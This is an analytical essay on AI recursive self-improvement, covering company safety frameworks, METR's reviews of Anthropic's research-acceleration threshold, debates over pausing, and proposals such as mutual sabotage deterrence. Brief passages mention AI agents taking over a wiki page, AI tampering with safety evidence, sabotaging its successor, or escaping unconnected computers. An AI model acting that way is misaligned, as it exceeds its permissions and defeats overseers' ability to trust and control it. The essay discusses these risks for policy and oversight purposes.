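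Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never acquires the ability to choose directions, the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person can direct more work. This goes too far, because any work that people still do at their old pace limits the speed-up. If choosing directions made up 5% of the original work, the whole job could go at most 20 times faster. Favaro and Clark make the same point about bottlenecks elsewhere in the piece. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to choose the directions too.

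### When Anthropic would pause

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Its actual position is more conditional. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, so that alignment research and society can catch up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful agreement would have to meet several conditions:

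- Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each of them can verify that the others have stopped, and that nobody is using the pause to get ahead in secret.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is probably the hardest of these. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheats could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, but building the equipment and the trust took decades. One laboratory could pause alone tomorrow, but they think this would do little except change who is in front.

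Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had made much the same argument in February, just after the company dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to Nolan, Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

### The call to slow down

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He reversed himself on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "We must slow the pace" at which models improve so that work on the risks could keep up.

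According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement (RSI) changed Amodei's mind. He said RSI was now happening across the industry, including at Anthropic. Three months earlier, Anthropic's own institute had written that RSI had not yet arrived. The two statements are compatible because, in Ball's summary, Amodei means AI getting better at building the next generation, while Favaro and Clark, writing for the institute, meant AI building it alone. But someone who read only the two headlines could easily think that RSI had begun over the summer.

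Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within hours. Hassabis called the direction "correct for meeting this critical moment" and added that the details need work, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). He was commenting on how fast the industry should go, and didn't say whether Google DeepMind's AI was improving itself. According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees.

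Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only one of the three steps in Amodei's plan is a commitment. In that step, Anthropic will give outside evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop inside the company. The other two steps are requests to everyone else.

Amodei also warned that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind, so by his argument American companies could slow down by roughly half a year at most unless China slows down too. In a second essay, published by early December, he proposed rules for AI legislation that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

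### Does the talk sell shares?

On 1 June 2026, three days before *When AI builds itself* came out, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and Nolan reported that observers wondered whether the warning was also meant to stir up hype. The Miami Herald wrote that Anthropic's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar". David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture", or using regulation to hold back rivals, an accusation Anthropic rejects.

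The timing is weak evidence of a financial motive. Amodei had described the feedback loop in January, when Quartz was already mocking a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Anthropic has raised money throughout its existence, so almost any warning it issued would have come shortly before or after a sale of shares.

Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence that recursive self-improvement is worth money to the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus made public in October, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that "closing the loop" is the core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who believe the warning about recursive self-improvement therefore have a reason to buy the shares.

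Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that the offering makes sense only to people who believe Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. The revenue figures don't support this. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. A valuation of $965 billion is about 14 times that annual figure, which is high, but revenue had just grown 45% in three months, and some investors would pay that much for growth alone. The spending plans fit Gruber's view better. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to compute, or 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it must be counting on becoming a much larger business.

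If talk of danger helped sell shares, Anthropic's prospectus should contain a lot of it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, and includes the possibility that the company's own technology could put humanity at risk. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length doesn't prove much. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He attributes this to a wish to sound like a normal company. If he's right, Anthropic expects talk of danger to put investors off, which contradicts the charge that such talk sells shares.

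Clark replies that the company's motive is to "Tell the whole story", the risks as well as the benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish data, some of it unflattering. When the Institute reported that engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. OpenAI published how often its agents need help. Still, the companies decide what outsiders see. Kahn reports that OpenAI failed to disclose that a group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Amodei concedes that in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

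Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than warnings or data. Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are meant to sell shares. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But such restrictions can cost less than they seem to. When OpenAI tightened security around its new Astra model in August, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

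Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone. On that reading Anthropic fails Sacks's test, but this doesn't show that its call is insincere, because a company that sincerely fears a race and one that only wants to win both have a reason not to drop out alone.

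A critic quoted by Willison (2026) proposed that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research and let everyone else have it. This would be a costlier and more convincing gesture, since the leader would give up its main advantage. (It wouldn't freeze the frontier, as the critic claims, because a rival could use the model to build a better one.)

Some people who take RSI just as seriously want the companies to stop. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build self-improving models, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that AI research was getting closer to full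 autonomy, and called the attempt to get there "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Share sales may affect when and how company leaders talk about RSI, but they don't explain why people who oppose building it also expect it.

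## When do company safety rules treat automated AI research as dangerous?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written down, in their frontier safety frameworks, how much automation of AI research they would treat as dangerous and what they would do about it. These frameworks list abilities that could make a model dangerous and the safeguards that each ability triggers. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until filters reliably block such requests. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers have published frameworks. Each company chooses its own thresholds for danger and usually also judges whether a model has crossed them.

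### The thresholds side by side

The thresholds for automated AI research come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised April 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (revised July 2026).

| Threshold | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security, and no release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
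| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | AI has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
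| Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4, and a safety case as above |
| Anthropic: automated R&D | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |

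OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and included self-improvement in a broader category called model autonomy. The 2025 version made "AI self-improvement" a separate category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the update also dropped the distinction between low and medium risk to focus on High and Critical. OpenAI was still using the framework in 2026, when it couldn't rule out that a new model had Critical hacking abilities.

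The High threshold describes AI that assists researchers. OpenAI's automated research intern, which can do some tasks that take days, seems close to that threshold. The Critical threshold is much higher. If OpenAI worked at five times its 2024 pace for four months, it would make 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could be sure the faster pace had lasted. A test that requires a sustained pace could therefore confirm an intelligence explosion only after the explosion was well under way.

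A superhuman research scientist might be an earlier sign, but the term is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI never explains how such a scientist would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. OpenAI also doesn't define safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Its promise to halt development is the strictest of the three companies', but OpenAI would also decide what ends the halt. The critique adds that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous biological and hacking abilities, but not for self-improvement.

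Google DeepMind's framework has covered machine-learning research since its first version in May 2024. The February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The current version refers only to "historical rates", without a number, which leaves more to Google's judgement and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the threshold has been met.

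The security levels follow a RAND Corporation scale that ranks a company's security by how strong an attacker it can stop from stealing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A thief could use a stolen model that can do AI research to build more powerful ones. Google DeepMind recommends somewhat weaker protection at the acceleration level because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a company's way of working, so stolen weights alone would be less useful. It recommends level 4 for full automation, but stresses that the whole industry must adopt this.

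Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, before it releases a model that has reached either threshold or puts it to high-risk use inside the company. It does not require one before developing the model further. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the changes, concludes that they improve the framework but that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

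### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold more often. Its first policy, in September 2023, addressed AI that could copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI research, and in March 2025 it split this into two, one for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that caused a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute.

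The consequences of crossing a threshold changed more than the wording. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't be sure of safety, a rule that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a binary trigger.

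Anthropic now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, at the automated-research threshold, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. These goals include unconventional security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development, and using AI to search those logs for signs of trouble from staff or other AI systems.

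Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. At this stage AI might have produced much of the safety evidence, so the developer would also have to consider whether the AI had tampered with it. Anthropic says it can't commit alone to meeting these standards.

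Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has crossed the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. It would also delay if every competitor near the threshold could already make such an argument and Anthropic couldn't. Neither situation is likely while several companies are close together and none has solved the safety problems, so crossing the threshold probably wouldn't slow Anthropic down.

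### What does "twice as fast" mean?

Besides testing its models' abilities, Google DeepMind looks at how fast its own research is going. That pace is unusually good evidence of what its models can do for AI research, because nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up Google's research. With weapons, by contrast, outsiders might try harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from a model.

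Outside evaluators have to rely more on tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten working days to test it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It didn't try to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold.

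Deciding what to measure is one difficulty for a company that sets a numerical threshold. Anthropic defines a doubling as one year in which AI progresses as much as it would have in two years at the baseline rate. In its example, the baseline is a year in which compute triples and better algorithms provide another threefold gain, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

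AI research tools mainly improve the algorithms. If compute still grew only threefold in a year, the algorithms would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times more efficient in that year to double overall progress. That is three years of threefold gains, so the progress multiplier would have to be three.

The researchers themselves would have to speed up even more. Ajeya Cotra (2026) assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' work and the compute for experiments matter about equally. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same compute would then take about nine times as much work, because progress grows only with the square root of work. She estimates roughly ten times, since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. One laboratory could therefore accurately call itself two, three or ten times as fast, depending on what it measured.

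The choice of baseline matters just as much. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Doubling that rate meant fitting two years of growth into one, or growing about a thousandfold in a year. The current version uses a ninefold baseline, though only as an illustration, and doubling that rate requires 81-fold growth. A year of hundredfold growth would therefore be enough under the ninefold baseline but fall far short under the 35-fold one.

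The current rule compares progress with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Using the fastest rate makes a false alarm less likely, because one unusually slow period can't make ordinary progress look like a doubling. But AI's help grew gradually, so the period without significant help has no clear end date. A recent baseline includes some of AI's effect, while an older one comes from a time when developers trained models quite differently.

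Anthropic also has to decide how much of any speed-up to credit to AI. A company that hires more researchers and buys more chips should progress faster even if its AI doesn't help. The rule requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which is sensible because nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without AI. The acceleration must also look likely to increase if the trend continues.

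In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI doubling what researchers achieve wouldn't cross its threshold if overall progress stayed constant. This could happen if good ideas became so scarce that researchers without AI would progress at half their former pace. Anthropic reasoned that such a slowdown could keep cancelling out the help from AI. It wrote that the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

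This exception makes sense in a test for an intelligence explosion, which requires progress to accelerate. But it also means a company could hand most of its research to AI without reaching the threshold, and some dangers, such as AI sabotaging its successor, don't depend on progress speeding up.

### What METR found in the February and August reports

Anthropic publishes its judgement about the threshold in a risk report every three to six months. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on the available tests, so the tests could no longer measure how much more it could do. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

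METR considered the survey weak evidence. It criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its own earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

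METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed in the end because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field.

By August, Anthropic was much closer to the threshold, though its *Risk Report* (2026) again rated the risk from automated research as low. A security writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes that conclusion as less confident than before, partly because the best tests were no longer informative. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said its research had become significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) specifies that the comparison is with the pace Anthropic would have had without AI.

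METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that research was going 1.97 times as fast on one leading indicator, and suggested it would be more informative to call this roughly two than less than two.

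METR's suggestion seems right. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so the public wording made a very close call sound like a clear one. Anthropic could reasonably have reported that it didn't know which side of the threshold it was on.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, though it is only useful if the company recognises it in time.

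### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Three days before METR's review came out, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to tell investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a longer extract. Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models. It had judged that no current model met the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data.

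Anthropic also admitted that it had noticed large accelerations of its research in the past only after they happened, and that this could happen again. This is a serious weakness in a rule that depends on the company noticing a change of speed.

Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in its new assessment of Anthropic and hadn't seen the unredacted text. She compared the wording of Anthropic's policy with METR's finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

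Her reading fits the wording well. The policy requires that Anthropic has observed or expects a doubling, but the link to AI need only be plausible. She also argues that the acceleration could compound, which would meet the condition that it looks likely to increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline may even be too demanding, since engineers were already getting some help from AI in those months.

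However, the same article gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's estimate, so the true figure could easily be below two. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Cotra's conclusion is therefore more likely than not to be right, but "already crossed" is more certain than the public evidence supports.

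Under the policy, the threshold counts as met only when Anthropic itself determines that it is. Anthropic would then have to get a full outside review of any later risk report that covered a model that met the threshold and was significantly redacted, and its promises to delay in certain circumstances would start to apply. The promises to delay would be the bigger change, because Anthropic has already voluntarily let METR review its reports.

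Anthropic also told investors that it was considering another revision of its policy to keep people in control of frontier development. It said it didn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. Such a promise would help, but it couldn't replace a limit on speed, because AI could double the pace of research again while people still approved every step.

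## What preparations have think tanks and researchers proposed?

A company's safety rules cover only its own models, but an intelligence explosion would also affect governments, armies and everyone else. Since early 2025, think tanks and researchers have proposed preparations ranging from giving civil servants better AI tools to threatening to sabotage a rival country's data centres.

### A century of progress in ten years

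The broadest proposal comes from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably take less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in one decade. In that decade, the US drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier decision.

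MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that automated AI research would set off an accelerating software feedback loop. Their main argument doesn't need one:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort, meaning all the research-related thinking that AI systems do, grows at least 25-fold a year. The computing power available to run models increases about 2.5 times, and models get about ten times cheaper to run at a given level of ability.
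3. If AI ever does as much research as people do, its growth rate will dominate the total from then on.
4. Suppose AI reaches that point only after training runs have stopped getting bigger, with no feedback loop and with other trends slowing down. Computing power for running models then doubles each year, and better algorithms add a 2.5-fold gain. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.
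5. To fit a century of progress into a decade, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold, or slightly less than double every year.

The 600-fold figure allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work, but a simpler calculation gives a similar answer. A century of human research, growing 4% a year, adds up to about 1,240 times the first year's effort. If effort doubled every year instead, ten years would add up to 1,023 times the first year's effort, or nearly a century's worth. The yearly doubling of computing power would achieve this even if algorithms stopped improving. At fivefold yearly growth, ten years would produce about 290 years' worth of research, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure of more than 300.

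But research also takes experiments, equipment and waiting, and more thinking by AI can't speed up a drug trial much. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, still far less than their low estimate of ten million. (A later passage gives the low estimate as ten billion, which conflicts with their table, but the argument works with either number.) The allowance is a guess, and if thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, progress could level off no matter how many AI researchers there are.

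They reply that progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance much faster than medicine. They add that with so much spare thinking available, AI could design each experiment extremely well and reuse old data. This is a reasonable defence of the average, but it weakens the comparison with the last century, when much of the danger came from physical inventions such as the atomic bomb. If a decade brought a century's progress in mathematics but only 20 years' progress in engineering, governments would have more time to deal with new weapons.

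### Which problems can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that could make the future much better or worse, depending on how people handle them. Losing control of AI is one, but they object to treating it as the only one that matters. An army of loyal robots would free a dictator from depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Companies may create digital beings before anyone knows whether they can suffer. The first country to claim resources in space could turn a brief technological lead into a lasting one.

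MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an aligned superintelligence could take care of some problems, but they don't think solving alignment is all people need to do. They argue that people should start now on any problem that will arrive before AI can help with it, or whose best opportunity for a solution will have passed by then.

| Problem | Leave it to later AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Yes | AI would soon do far more than the early work achieved |
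| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few experts would still be useful |
| A small group using AI to seize power | No | AI could make this possible before superintelligence, and the group would then control later systems |
| A US–China deal to share the benefits | No | Whoever wins the race has no reason to share |
| Putting responsible people in charge | No | Replacing leaders can take years |
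| Rules for settling other star systems | Partly | A treaty now could delay launches until AI can help to write better rules |

The deal between the US and China depends on neither side knowing who will win. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources has the same expected value as a 20% chance of getting everything, but most governments would prefer the guarantee because it removes the risk of getting nothing. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share. It could also break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

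Researchers mostly recommend measures that would improve many kinds of decisions, because they can't predict every problem an intelligence explosion would bring, just as nobody in 1925 could have listed the problems of the next hundred years. Governments could let civil servants who do sensitive work use the best AI models, which many can't easily do now. Developers could decide in advance how a model should respond if a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. Democracies could spread data centres and chip suppliers among themselves so that no one country controls them all. Machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for reckless companies, but they would have to act before AI could replace them.

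MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the explosion, and suggest starting it sooner as one way to do that. Faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for improvement later, so a feedback loop would run out earlier. This seems risky, because nobody knows how capable AI has to be before the loop starts, and an earlier start would leave less time for the other preparations.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

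The same month, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats an intelligence explosion mainly as a threat that one state poses to another. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that is fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted. This is close to the strict definition of recursive self-improvement.

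*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them completely. Because rivals could not trust a promise not to do this, each would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. Sabotage looks feasible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily. If every country expects sabotage, none should make an all-out attempt to gain sole control. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that the threat is to stop a project before it finishes, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

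On this argument, a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI, such as the US-China commission recommended in 2024, would invite the attack that ended it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* refers to an earlier AI safety proposal that also relied on the threat of force, an international agreement whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM could begin without any agreement, and its supporters hope fear of sabotage would then push countries towards one. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke them, to escalate in steps and to accept inspections. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

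The strongest objection is that countries can't see each other's progress well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built relatively cheaply. A government could miss a breakthrough and fail to act in time, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project and start a war. More spying would help, but the same spies could steal a rival's methods and speed up the race.

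An intelligence recursion would be especially hard to detect. A data centre where AI does all the research looks much like one where people approve each step when seen from outside. METR read private Anthropic figures and still couldn't say with confidence whether the company's research had doubled in speed, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information than METR did.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both the criticism and this reply.) They think that under most forecasts, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for rivals to react. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact red line. For example, no country has taken down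 the US power grid, even though the US has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response.

They are right that frightened governments might attack anyway. But a public commitment to sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous, because a government that has made that commitment would look weak if it didn't act on the alarm. The comparison with the power grid is also imperfect, because a change in who does the research isn't obvious in the way a blackout is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford also considers the lack of a clear red line a serious difference from nuclear deterrence.

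Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation raise another problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is attacked. Suppose sabotage would stop 80% of attempts to dominate the world through AI. A country that tries anyway has a 20% chance of succeeding and, if sabotage is the only penalty, risks little more than the money it spends. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its defiance would justify stronger measures. This helps, but it means that the real deterrent for a determined government is the fear of a wider war. Poor monitoring makes the problem worse, because a secret project is more likely to succeed when rivals may fail to detect it.

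### Preparing for more than one future

Both of Rehman's co-authors have proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends that the US and China show restraint, reassure each other and make themselves less vulnerable. He considers a standing threat of preventive attack neither credible nor stable.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also reject an all-out race. They think it would rely on the expectation, which may be false, that the first country to reach AGI gets an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In nuclear strategy, a country can "ride out" an attack if enough of its forces survive, so it doesn't have to rush to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure to be similarly resilient, so that an attack would achieve little. A country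 with such infrastructure could keep developing AI without betting on how fast AI will improve.

Frelinger and Mueller's proposal to protect data centres against attack conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a country that protects its project too well would seem to be preparing to dominate others. Frelinger and Mueller's approach depends less on predicting an explosion, because protection is useful even if AI improves slowly. But if a rival were months from a decisive advantage, surviving an attack on one's own data centres wouldn't be enough to stop the rival.

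### Three priorities for governments

In September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint appeal to policymakers, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Another co-author, Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, also co-wrote the 2009 panel report that recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

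Chan and colleagues write that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. They judge the evidence preliminary and mixed, but think governments should prepare now because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, states their claim more strongly, writing that they say self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but adds that they consider it far from certain.

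Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Developers use their best models internally before anyone else sees them, and the existing reporting laws either don't properly cover that use or don't specify which figures to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring leading companies to give officials and auditors three kinds of information:

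- To estimate how likely an explosion is, officials need to know what holds research back and how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI that does research.
- To notice when one begins, they need the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- To judge the danger of losing control, they need to know how people supervise the AI, when companies give it more responsibility, and what has gone wrong.

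This would require a law, standard definitions and a body with enough experts to check the answers. Governments could also station inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Inspections would go much further than the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which concerns voluntary agreements with companies. They would also reduce the problem METR faced when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence, since an official inspector could see such figures without publishing them.

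The second priority is to develop ways to steer an explosion or limit its speed. A government could make further development conditional on safety measures, or cap how much more capable AI may become within a given period. It could keep some automated research on computers with no outside connection, so that a misbehaving system couldn't easily escape. Chan and colleagues also suggest working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. This would require distinguishing research from the same model's work for customers, as would California's proposed caps on compute for self-improvement.

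Limits in one country would mainly help its rivals, so Chan and colleagues want research into how to verify international agreements. They also want governments to share incident reports, run war games, and clarify whether they would try to deter another country from scaling up automated research. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy* on deterrence without endorsing a policy of sabotage. Besides slowing AI, governments could use prizes, tax breaks or free computing power to direct more AI towards safety research and neglected diseases.

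Their third priority is to prepare society for the effects. AI might speed up attack and defence equally in computer security, but not in biology, because a new virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make and administer each dose of a vaccine. Governments would therefore have to pay for medical defences before a threat appears. They would also need emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control over AI, and staff with enough practice using AI to act quickly.

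Chan and colleagues also worry that AI could weaken the checks on those in power, including governments. They suggest requiring officials' AI to obey the law, and giving courts, legislatures and citizens' groups AI good enough to help them challenge abuses. Legislatures usually take years to create safeguards like these. A badly designed power to slow AI research could also weaken those checks, by letting a government hold back every company except its favourite.

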